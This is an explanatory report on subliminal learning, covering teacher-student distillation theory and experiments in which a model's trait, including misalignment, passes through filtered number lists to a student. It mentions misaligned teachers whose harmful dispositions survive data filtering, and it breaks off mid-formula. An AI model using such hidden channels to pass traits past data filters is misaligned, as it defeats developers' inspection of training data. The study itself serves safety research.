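# Subliminal learning: how generated data with no visible trace of a trait passes it from one model to another

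## What subliminal learning is and the ideas needed to follow it

Subliminal learning occurs when one language model acquires a trait by training on the output of another, although that output has no apparent relation to the trait. The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. A trait can be any measurable tendency of the teacher, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal.

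In a typical experiment, the experimenter turns an ordinary chat model into a "teacher" by placing the sentence "You love owls" before everything it reads, then asks it to continue short lists of numbers. In one exchange from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asked for up to ten more values of at most three digits. It replies with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436 and so on. A script discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The experimenter then trains a copy of the original chat model, called the "student", on the remaining lists, without the owl sentence. The student sees only thousands of lists of numbers in this training, but when asked for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than the original model did.

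Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, treat subliminal learning as a three-stage pipeline of teacher, filter and student. Most later experiments change one stage and keep the other two. The filter can be very strict. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, keep only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. The amount of data also varies. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, train each student on 10,000 lists, while Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, use 100,000.

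Experimenters usually measure the trait by asking the student some fifty differently worded questions, sampling many answers to each, and calculating the share that name the animal. Saying that a student "loves owls" means only that this share is high. The measure can miss a preference that shows up in other kinds of answers. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their animal when given everyday requests, such as one for a short story.

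A raw count also needs a baseline, since any training on number lists may disturb a model. The usual baseline is a control student, trained the same way on lists from a teacher without the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), long training on numbers damaged the general language ability of students and controls about equally. The controls did not pick up the preference for the animal, so the damage alone cannot explain it. In this report, transfer means how far the student exceeds its baseline.

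Alex Cloud, Minh Le, James Chua and colleagues, from Anthropic and the research group Truthful AI, first reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for control students. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, reprinted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), the effect also appeared with computer code and written-out reasoning, but not when teacher and student had different base models. Language Log also objects to the name. The objection has some merit, because in psychology a subliminal stimulus is one that a person could interpret if it lasted longer or were stronger, and nobody has found a comparable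 way to make the trait visible in the number lists.

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and a natural precaution is to remove whatever looks bad before training begins. An affection for owls is harmless, but subliminal learning could also carry harmful traits past this filter. Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher, meaning one disposed to harmful behaviour that its developers would not want. They removed numbers with negative associations from its lists, but the student still produced harmful outputs, as Nature Asia reports. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) are concerned about subtler cases, such as a model that behaves well except where it can quietly promote one person's or one government's agenda. If such dispositions pass between models in the same way, reading the training data gives much less assurance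 than it seems to.

### Weights, probabilities and training

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words or digits. For each token that could come next, the model computes a score, or logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into next-token probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

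$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. To write text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats.

Training adjusts the weights. It needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. The gradient of the loss has one entry for every weight, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. One training step moves all the weights a short distance against the gradient:

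$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The formula doesn't confine a step to one subject. The same weights produce number lists and answers about animals, so a step that improves the lists can also shift the answers. Such side effects are ordinary, but that doesn't explain why the shift is towards owls when the loss is computed only on number lists.

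Developers train models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at any point. Research on subliminal learning uses "base model" a little more loosely, to mean whichever pretrained checkpoint the teacher and student start from, even if it has already been trained further as a chat assistant.

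A system prompt is an instruction at the start of every input that changes what the model does without changing its weights. In the owl run, the teacher's trait comes only from its system prompt. The student never receives that prompt, so its trait can only be in its weights. Experimenters can also give the teacher its trait by fine-tuning it or by adding a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the model's internal activations towards the trait while it runs.

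Most of the experiments do not adjust every weight of the student. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. The weights of a model sit in large matrices, and for each matrix $W_0$ the method learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank is the inner size $r$ of the product, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights for GPT-3. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction to each matrix can have. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether that limit is what makes subliminal learning possible.

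### Distillation and dark knowledge

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, and it was common long before the owl experiment. Its normal purpose is to transfer ability from a strong, expensive model to a cheaper one. The *International AI Safety Report* cites DeepSeek, which fine-tuned other models on reasoning produced by its R1 model. The owl run also trains a student on a teacher's outputs, but not to transfer ability, since the two models are equally capable and differ only in the trait.

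There are two ways to do it, as the textbook chapter on synthetic data in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out: the student can match the teacher's output predictions directly, or it can simply train on text that the teacher wrote. The second is hard-label distillation. At each position the student sees one token, the one that the teacher happened to draw, and its loss is $-\log p_S(y)$, where $p_S(y)$ is the probability the student gave to that token. In soft-label distillation the student sees the teacher's probability $p_T(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and a common choice of loss is the cross-entropy

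$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v).$$

Some experimenters keep only the teacher's most probable tokens. Dubiński and colleagues, for instance, keep the top 32. In the on-policy variant, which Tang and colleagues describe as a growing part of model development, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

Soft labels contain far more information than hard labels. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made the classic case for them. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reveals something about how it generalizes. This hidden information is called dark knowledge, after the title of a set of slides by the same three researchers. In the slides' example, the hard label for a picture of a dog has a 1 for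 "dog" and zeros elsewhere, while the trained models' combined output has 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". A student that sees only the hard label cannot learn that a dog is more like a cow than like a car. Raising the temperature makes such small probabilities large enough to influence training.

One experiment by Hinton and colleagues resembles subliminal learning. They distilled a large network into a small one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing every image of a 3 from the student's training set. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from one badly set number, which controlled how readily it answered "3" in general. After they corrected that number, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. It could learn about threes from images of twos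 and eights because the teacher's labels gave those images a little probability of being a "3", more for some than for others.

So researchers knew by 2015 that a student can learn about something absent from its training examples. But only the images of threes were missing, and the labels still included a probability for "3". Soft-label distillation can pass on information in the same way in a language model. A list of numbers may contain no animals, but the teacher's probabilities at each position still include a small one for "owl", which filtering the text does not remove.

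Hard labels rule out that route, which makes the owl run more puzzling, but they still carry information about the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher draws its tokens at temperature 1, the hard-label loss at a given position is on average exactly equal to the soft-label cross-entropy. A large sample of text is therefore a noisy record of the probabilities that produced it. Suppose the owl prompt raises the chance of a 5 in some context from 10% to 11%. No single list could reveal this, and no reader would notice it, but training can pick up the difference over ten thousand lists. After filtering, the lists record the teacher's tendencies among numbers. The central question about the effect is how learning these tendencies leads the student to favour an animal.

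### Semantic and non-semantic signals

The owl prompt must alter the teacher's numbers somehow, or the student would end up like the control. Hadley and Gultepe distinguish two ways this could happen. A teacher with a prompt about cats, for example, might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or more thirteens because black cats are associated with bad luck. This kind of shift is semantic because it comes from associations the model learned from human text. The cat prompt might also make some digits more frequent for reasons found only in the model's weights. Many concepts share the same internal components, so activity that represents cats may accidentally raise the scores for certain digits. This produces a non-semantic signal, a statistical pattern that affects a model trained on it but does not express the trait in its meaning.

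A semantic signal, such as the association between cats and the number nine, should have some effect on student models from any company, because their training text also mentions cats' nine lives. A careful enough reader might also catch it. A signal that comes from an accident in one set of weights should matter mainly to a student with the same accident, and the data would contain nothing for a reader to understand. With such a signal, similar traits need not leave similar traces. Hadley and Gultepe point out that a prompt about lions and a prompt about tigers could produce number lists with no particular resemblance to each other.

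A semantic signal can be so faint that human readers and AI judges both miss it, so failing to find meaning in a dataset does not show that its signal is non-semantic. A dataset can also contain both semantic and non-semantic signals. Blank and colleagues argue that pushing a model towards a concept changes its output in some ways that any model would share and in others that are specific to that model.

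### Two meanings of shared initialization

If the signal depends on arbitrary details of the weights, it matters how much the teacher and student have in common. The literature often says they need a "shared initialization", a phrase with two meanings.

In the first, teacher and student start from the same pretrained checkpoint, as they do in nearly all the language-model experiments. When the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, its weights are identical to the student's when the student's training begins. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

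In the second sense, two models share an initialization if they started from the same random weights, which a computer generates from a seed before pretraining. Models that share a checkpoint also share these starting weights, but the reverse isn't always true. Two developers could start with the same random weights, pretrain on different text, or on the same text in a different order, and finish with quite different checkpoints.

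In a small image classifier with no pretraining, the two meanings coincide because the random weights are the starting point for both teacher and student. Cloud and colleagues illustrated their theorem with such a classifier, which probably helped the ambiguity survive. In a language model, a whole pretraining run separates the random weights from the starting point, so we can infer little about one from evidence about the other. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, a result that Dubiński and colleagues restate. Those models came from different companies and differed in nearly everything, so we can't tell from this result which difference was responsible.

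Separating the possibilities requires models that differ in only one respect, and few exist because each needs its own pretraining run. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides some by adding 45 pretraining runs of the small, openly available Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Tang and colleagues used models from this set, and retrained some themselves, to vary the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They then used other models to vary the pretraining text, model size and architecture.

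## Why one training step on a teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher

Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies to a student that shares its teacher's starting weights. It holds for any inputs, including number lists and random noise, because the proof does not depend on their content.

### The proof for a squared-error loss

The teacher and student start as copies of the same model, with weights $\theta_0$. An experimenter fine-tunes the teacher to give it a trait, which changes its weights by $\Delta$, to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student's weights are still $\theta_0$. Both $\theta_0$ and $\Delta$ are lists with one number for each weight.

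Give both models the same input and write $f(\theta)$ for the outputs, such as the logits, of the model with weights $\theta$. The Jacobian $J$ converts a small change in the weights into the change in the outputs that it causes. It is a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output rises as that weight increases from its starting value. If $\Delta$ is small, then

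$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta) - f(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta.$$

The teacher's outputs therefore differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. Suppose the student trains to close this gap, with half the squared difference between the two models' outputs as its loss. The gradient of that loss at $\theta_0$ is $J^\top$ times the student's outputs minus the teacher's, or about $-J^\top J\Delta$. One step of size $\alpha$ against the gradient changes the student's weights by

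$$\delta = \alpha J^\top J \Delta.$$

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce the proof to these two formulas. The remaining question is whether $\delta$ points toward the teacher. The inner product of two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, is positive when they point partly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point partly in opposite directions. Here it is

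$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \alpha\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \alpha \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

and a sum of squares cannot be negative.

The result depends on the Jacobian appearing twice. $J$ turns the teacher's weight change into a difference in outputs, and $J^\top$ turns that difference back into a change in the student's weights. To see why this change always points toward the teacher, suppose the teacher's training raised a single weight. If raising that weight raises the output, the teacher's output is higher than the student's, and training raises the student's weight to reduce the difference. If raising it lowers the output, the teacher's output is lower, and training again raises the student's weight. This holds whether the output is a digit in a number list or an answer about owls.

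With many inputs, the student takes the average of the individual steps, and the inner product is the average of the individual squares. None of these squares is negative, so no collection of inputs can push the student away from the teacher. If the inner product is positive, the student ends up closer to the teacher for small enough $\alpha$. The squared distance between them changes by $-2\Delta\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and as $\alpha$ shrinks, the second term shrinks faster than the first.

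### Next-token probabilities and sampled text

Language models train on cross-entropy, not squared error, but the argument is nearly the same. In soft-label distillation, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities that the shared starting model gives to the next token. For a small $\Delta$, the teacher's probabilities differ from these by about $FJ\Delta$, where $F = \mathrm{diag}(p_0) - p_0 p_0^\top$ is the matrix that turns small changes in logits into changes in probabilities. The student's step is then $\alpha J^\top F J\Delta$, and its inner product with $\Delta$ is

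$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \alpha\,(J\Delta)^\top F\,(J\Delta) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p_0}\big[(J\Delta)_v\big].$$

The right-hand side is the variance of how much the teacher's new weights have shifted each token $v$'s logit, with tokens weighted by their probability. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every logit has moved by the same amount, which would leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged.

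Training on sampled text gives the same step on average. Take the earlier example, in which the starting model gives the digit 5 a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 11%. Whenever the teacher writes a 5 there, training pushes up the student's logit for 5 in proportion to 0.90, which is how far the student's probability fell short of certainty. Whenever the teacher writes something else, training pushes the same logit down in proportion to 0.10. Over many draws, the average push is

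$$0.11 \times 0.90 - 0.89 \times 0.10 = 0.01,$$

exactly the push that the soft labels would have given, $0.11 - 0.10$. For a control student, whose teacher writes a 5 only 10% of the time, the average is zero.

The same holds for every token and every context. But a single sampled token moves the student away from the teacher if the teacher's new weights made that token less likely. In the example, individual pushes have a standard deviation of about 0.31, thirty times the average push, so it takes roughly a thousand draws for the standard error to shrink to the size of the average.

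*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) lists several ways real datasets depart from this ideal: the student trains on a finite sample, the teacher may write at a temperature other than 1 or choose only among its most likely tokens, and experimenters usually filter the replies. Filtering need not defeat the argument. If the experimenter applies the same filter to the control student's data, then to first order the difference between the two students' average steps has an inner product with $\Delta$ equal to $\alpha$ times another variance. This is the variance, among replies that pass the filter, of the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability for a reply and the starting model's. It is zero only if the teacher's new weights have changed the probability of every surviving reply by the same factor, and filtering out every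 mention of owls does not make those factors equal.

### From the teacher's weights to its trait

Moving toward the teacher's weights is not yet the same as acquiring its trait. To connect the two, let $L_{\text{trait}}$ be a loss that is low when a model shows the trait, such as the cross-entropy on the answer "owl" to questions about favourite animals. Suppose the teacher got its trait from a single gradient step on this loss, so that $\Delta = -\eta \nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. The student's step on unrelated data then changes the trait loss to

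$$L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0) + \nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0) \cdot \delta = L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0) - \frac{\alpha}{\eta}\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2.$$

The student was never trained on questions about animals, but its loss on them falls or stays level. With cross-entropy, the variance replaces $\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2$, and the conclusion is the same.

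The approximation drops a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the trait loss. This term shrinks with the square of the step size, so it is harmless for a small step, but for a large one it can outweigh the gain. Kitkana and Arora (2026) write out the expansion in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

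The assumption that the teacher takes only one step is harder to meet. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, call it an idealization because real teachers train for many steps. After many steps, $\Delta$ is a sum of gradients from different points in training, and it may point in quite a different direction from the gradient at $\theta_0$. The student's step still has a non-negative inner product with $\Delta$, as long as $\Delta$ is small enough for the linear approximation. But a step toward the teacher's final parameters could at first raise the trait loss, even though the loss is lower at those parameters.

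### A model with two weights

A model with two weights illustrates the geometry. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning moves the teacher to $\Delta = (0.2, 0)$. The trait output equals the first weight, so its gradient is $(1, 0)$. The trait measures 0.2 in the teacher and 0 in the student before training. The student trains with squared error and a step size of $\alpha = 0.5$, without training on the trait output.

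Suppose the training input has an output with gradient $(1, 1)$, so that this output is the sum of the two weights. The teacher gives 0.2 on it and the student gives 0. One step moves the student by

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times (1, 1) = (0.1, 0.1).$$

The student's trait output is now 0.1, half of the teacher's. Training also raised the student's second weight, which is unchanged in the teacher, because the gap in the training output could have come from either weight. The student's output on this input is now exactly 0.2, so the loss is zero and further training on the same input would not change it, although it still differs from the teacher.

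Training then uses a second input, whose output has gradient $(1, -1)$. The teacher outputs 0.2 on it and the student, at $(0.1, 0.1)$, outputs 0. A step moves the student by $0.5 \times 0.2 \times (1, -1) = (0.1, -0.1)$, to $(0.2, 0)$. It now has the teacher's weights and all of the trait. Neither input was related to the trait, but together they were enough to determine how the teacher's weights had changed.

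The student learns nothing from an input whose output has gradient $(0, 1)$, because the teacher and the student both output 0 on it and there is no error to correct. In a real model, some changes to the weights also have no first-order effect on any output in the training data. Zhang and Chen describe such changes as lying in the null space of $J$, and a student cannot learn about them by matching those outputs.

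How much of the trait a student acquires depends on $c$, the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the training output and $\Delta$. If the trait's own gradient points along $\Delta$, a student that trains from $\theta_0$ until it matches the teacher on this one output acquires a fraction $c^2$ of the trait. In the example, the gradient $(1, 1)$ is at 45 degrees to $\Delta$, so $c^2$ is one half. In a model with billions of weights, two unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles. With a cosine of 0.01, a single output would pass on one ten-thousandth of the trait, and a noticeable effect would take many outputs that each reveal a different part of $\Delta$.

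### When teacher and student come from different base models

The proof uses the same $J$ for both models, which is justified only if they have the same weights. The following illustrative linear approximation extends the argument to different base models, but isn't part of Cloud and colleagues' theorem. Let $J_T$ be the Jacobian of the teacher's base model and $J_S$ that of the student's.

The two base models disagree on most inputs before anyone adds a trait, and much of the student's first step goes into closing that gap. Comparing the student with a control student, trained on the outputs of the teacher's base model, removes that part. If $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the outputs of the two base models, the student's step is $\alpha J_S^\top(f_T + J_T\Delta - f_S)$ and the control student's is $\alpha J_S^\top(f_T - f_S)$. The difference between them is

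$$\alpha J_S^\top J_T \Delta.$$

This is no longer a matrix times its own transpose, so its sign isn't guaranteed. "Toward the teacher" may also be undefined, because the two models can have different numbers of weights. We can still ask whether the student shows more of the trait than the control student does.

In the two-weight model, a student that starts from different weights than the teacher can show less of the trait after training. Suppose the training output has gradient $(1, 1)$ in both models, as before. The trait again raises the teacher's output by 0.2, and the student moves by $(0.1, 0.1)$ relative to the control. If the trait output has gradient $(0, -1)$ in the student's base model, this first step lowers the trait by 0.1. If the gradient is $(0, 1)$ instead, the same step raises the trait by 0.1, as much as when both models started from the same weights.

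A small rearrangement shows what decides between these cases. In each model, let $k$ be the inner product between the gradient of the training output and the gradient of the trait output. It measures how closely the two outputs are coupled, meaning how far training on one shifts the other. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step of size $\eta$ that raised the trait output, one training step changes the student's trait output by

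$$\alpha\,\eta\,k_S\,k_T.$$

The factor $k_T$ is there because the trait has to affect the teacher's numbers, and $k_S$ is there because learning those numbers has to affect the student's trait. When the models share their weights, the product is $k^2$ and every input contributes positively or not at all. When they don't, some inputs can strengthen the trait and others weaken it, and the result depends on whether the two models' couplings agree more often than they disagree. (Li and colleagues build a more general theory, for networks with many outputs, on a chain of two such couplings.)

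This makes the distinction between semantic and non-semantic signals precise. Couplings learned from human text should have the same sign in both models, so their products should be positive. Accidental couplings in models with unrelated weights will agree in sign about as often as they disagree, so their products will tend to cancel.

Hadley and Gultepe make a similar argument in words. They reason that the student can recover the right trait from the teacher's numbers only if both models share the structures that map traits to shifts in the output, and conclude that a shared initialization is required. The algebra supports their premise better than their conclusion, because it requires only that the two models' couplings agree on balance. Starting from the same weights is the only way to guarantee this for every trait and every dataset. Different base models lack that guarantee but can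 still pass on a trait, and Tang and colleagues observed transfer between models with different random starting weights.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Even when the two models start from the same weights, the theorem guarantees only the direction of one small step. Zhang and Chen describe it as a local statement about weights near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora stress that it uses the gradient at the initial weights and does not guarantee anything about the student's gradients later in training.

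The number of steps would not matter if the Jacobian stayed constant. The student would then approach a definite endpoint, for which Zhang and Chen give a formula. Leaving out a small term that they add for numerical stability, it is

$$\Delta_{\text{pub}} = J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} J \Delta,$$

the part of the teacher's weight change that the training outputs reveal. (If some of these outputs duplicate one another, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) For the input with gradient $(1, 1)$, this gives $(0.1, 0.1)$, the point where the student came to rest. The inner product of $\Delta_{\text{pub}}$ with $\Delta$ is never negative, so in a perfectly linear model the guarantee would extend to the whole of training.

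In a real network, the Jacobian changes as the weights do. According to Zhang and Chen, a stronger trait, with a larger $\Delta$, at first makes the teacher easier to tell apart from the starting model and gives the student a clearer signal, but beyond some point the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. Many different weight changes can then produce similar outputs, and the student may fit the teacher's outputs with a change that lacks the trait. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the alignment lasts over thousands of steps, and most of the direct measurements come from small image classifiers.

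The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most of the experiments use Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step separately for each weight. This rescaling can move the student away from the teacher. Suppose the teacher's change is $\Delta = (0.1, -0.2)$ and the training output has gradient $(1, 0.1)$. The teacher's output is then 0.08 higher than the student's, and a plain gradient step moves the student mostly along the first weight, which brings it closer to the teacher. Adam's first step instead increases both weights by practically the same amount, in the direction $(1, 1)$. The inner product of $(1, 1)$ with $\Delta$ is $-0.1$, so this step leads away from the teacher. The guarantee for the trait loss would return if teacher and student rescaled their steps identically, but Adam computes its scaling from the gradients, which differ because the two models train on different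 data.

### Teachers that have only a prompt

The largest gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the theorem, as it stands, doesn't apply to prompted teachers. The proof starts with a teacher whose weights have changed by $\Delta$, but a prompted teacher, like the one in the owl run, has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta$ is zero. Hu and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues used both fine-tuned and prompted teachers, and that later work has often focused on prompted ones.

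Part of the calculation still holds when the teacher's trait comes from a prompt. Let $d$ be the change that the prompt makes to the model's outputs on a number request. The student's step is $\alpha J^\top d$, which makes its numbers more like the teacher's but need not move its trait toward the teacher's. In the two-weight model, suppose that a prompt, and not a weight change, raises the teacher's training output by 0.2. The student still moves to $(0.1, 0.1)$. Its trait rises by 0.1 if the trait output has gradient $(1, 0)$ and falls by 0.1 if the gradient is $(0, -1)$, whatever effect the prompt has on the teacher's own trait. The proof depends on a single weight change causing both the altered numbers and the trait, which happens in a fine-tuned teacher but not in a prompted one.

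Hu and colleagues treat the prompted case as context distillation, an established technique for training a model to behave, without a prompt, as it would with one. With data that the teacher samples in the ideal way, the student's expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = H(p_{\text{prompted}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{prompted}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}).$$

The entropy $H$ measures the randomness in the teacher's replies, which training the student cannot change. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the prompted teacher's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Training therefore pushes the student to act as if it had the prompt, at least when it continues number lists.

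The KL divergence between teacher and student is not negligible at the start of training. Hu and colleagues generated number lists with the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under prompts about four different animals. On held-out lists, the untrained model's average loss was 0.410 with the prompt that produced them and 0.516 with its default prompt. The difference of about 0.11 estimates the divergence. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt achieves as low an expected loss as the true one, so the lists in principle identify the prompt. But a student learns by adjusting its weights, and many changes to the weights could improve its predictions of the numbers without affecting its answers about animals. We can't infer from the proof which of these changes training will find.

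*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory for prompted teachers. It scores each reply by its preference gap, which is the reply's log-probability under the trait prompt minus its average log-probability under several neutral prompts. For replies that the prompted teacher writes, the expected gap equals an average of KL divergences, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution of replies. A single reply can have a gap of either sign, as a single token could in the example with the digit 5.

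To relate these gaps to the student's behaviour, Liu and colleagues assume that the log-probability of a reply is roughly the inner product of two short vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the request and its reply. Adding a trait prompt then shifts the system prompt's vector in a particular direction, and the student can make the same shift by changing its weights. Each training reply's contribution to the student's shift is its gap times a non-negative factor, plus a residual. If the gap terms add up to more than the size of the accumulated residuals, the student has moved in the trait's direction. This result is weaker than Cloud and colleagues' theorem because the residual is defined as whatever the gap terms leave unexplained, including the effects of the optimizer, so it is not guaranteed in advance to be small.

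Liu and colleagues checked the assumptions on Qwen and Llama models. After they removed the part of the log-probabilities common to all neutral prompts, three dimensions captured between 72.5% and 90.3% of the remaining variation, so the short-vector assumption is reasonable but far from exact. Across 1,000 replies in each of four settings, a reply's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the shift caused by one training step on that reply. They then sorted the replies into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated strongly (0.77 to 0.85) with its student's total shift. The signal is weak in any one reply but builds up over many, as the calculation for sampled text suggests.

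The link missing from the prompted case could also come from inside the model. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations has the same effect as changing a bias, which is one of its weights. If the owl prompt acts mainly as such a vector, then some weight change reproduces both the teacher's numbers and its preference for owls, and the original proof applies to that change. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector reproduces most of the effect of such prompts, and Amjith and colleagues found that students moved, on average, 26% of the way along the direction in which the teacher's prompt shifts the activations.

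## Tests of the theory in small image classifiers

Small image classifiers are the easiest place to test Cloud and colleagues' theorem, because a run takes minutes and researchers can measure every gradient. The same group designed the standard experiment, which uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits.

The network usually has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an image, followed by two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten are class outputs, one for each digit, and the other three are extra outputs with no assigned meaning (papers also call them auxiliary, no-class or ghost outputs). The experimenter gives a network random weights and makes two copies. One copy, the teacher, trains on labelled digits, with a loss that depends only on the ten class outputs. Its extra outputs also change, because they are computed from the same hidden layers. The other copy, the student, trains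 on images of random noise to match the teacher's extra outputs. Its training includes no digits, labels or class outputs from the teacher. Blank and colleagues report that in the original experiment the student still classified over half of real digits correctly from its class outputs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The trait here is the ability to classify digits. The signal cannot be semantic, since the images are noise and the outputs have no meaning. The student also learns the labels its particular teacher uses. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels that misnamed every digit, and their students learned the same wrong names.

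### How a small alignment adds up

The theorem covers one step from the shared starting weights, but a student takes hundreds. To study the later steps, Kitkana and Arora ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, training each student for five passes over 60,000 noise images, or roughly 295 steps. During training, they compared the gradients of two losses at the student's current weights: the distillation loss, on which the student trains, and the trait loss, which is the cross-entropy on 10,000 digits that neither model trained on. When the cosine between the two gradients is positive, a small step down the distillation gradient also lowers the trait loss.

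The students' accuracy averaged 55.3%, ranging from 26% to 76% across seeds. The cosine averaged only 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. It was highest early in training, when the trait loss was falling fastest.

A cosine of 0.0075 means that the gradients are almost at right angles, but two random directions in a space with about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, typically have a cosine of only about 0.002. The small average alignment also adds up over many steps, while the fluctuations around it largely cancel. For a rough estimate, suppose that the cosines follow a bell curve and vary independently from step to step. If their mean is 0.0075 and 78% are positive, their standard deviation is about 0.01, so the fluctuation on a single step is larger than the mean. Over 295 steps, however, the cosines add up to about 2.2, while the fluctuations grow only with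 the square root of the number of steps and come to about 0.17.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the alignment. Whenever the distillation gradient $g_d$ had a positive cosine with the trait gradient $g_t$, they replaced it with

$$\tilde g_d = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert^2}\, g_t,$$

which is at right angles to the trait gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, but the distillation loss followed practically the same curve as before. To first order, removing a component with cosine $c$ costs the student a fraction $c^2$ of its progress on the distillation loss. At the average cosine, that is less than a hundredth of one percent. A student can therefore match the extra outputs about equally well with or without learning to read digits, and the slight tilt of the ordinary gradient decides which happens.

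This is good evidence that the alignment causes the transfer, but the test removed only the pushes toward the trait. Kitkana and Arora left the gradient unchanged on steps where the cosine was negative, which kept the pushes against the trait. Removing the component on every step, whatever its sign, would measure more cleanly how much transfer depends on it. Liminal training, a proposed defence that only weakens the alignment early in training, still left accuracy at 49.0%.

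Madl varied the alignment by changing the noise, and measured it before training each student as the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's weight change $\Delta$. Across 54 kinds of noise, the rank correlation between this cosine and the student's final accuracy was about 0.95. Madl also mixed two kinds of noise in different proportions while holding the overall strength of the input fixed. As the cosine rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. Meanwhile, the gradient shrank and the students reduced their distillation loss by less, so neither larger updates nor a better fit to the extra outputs can explain the gain.

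### From the extra outputs to the class outputs

These measurements show that training on the extra outputs improves the class outputs, but not how. Li and colleagues trace the effect through the hidden layers. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer on an image $x$. The class outputs are $W_c\,g(x)$ and the extra outputs are $W_e\,g(x)$, where the matrices $W_c$ and $W_e$ are the class head and the extra head. The two heads are connected only through their shared input, $g(x)$.

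Training on one image also changes the hidden activations on others. If $J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian of the activations on $x$, the kernel

$$K(x,n) = J_g(x)\,J_g(n)^\top$$

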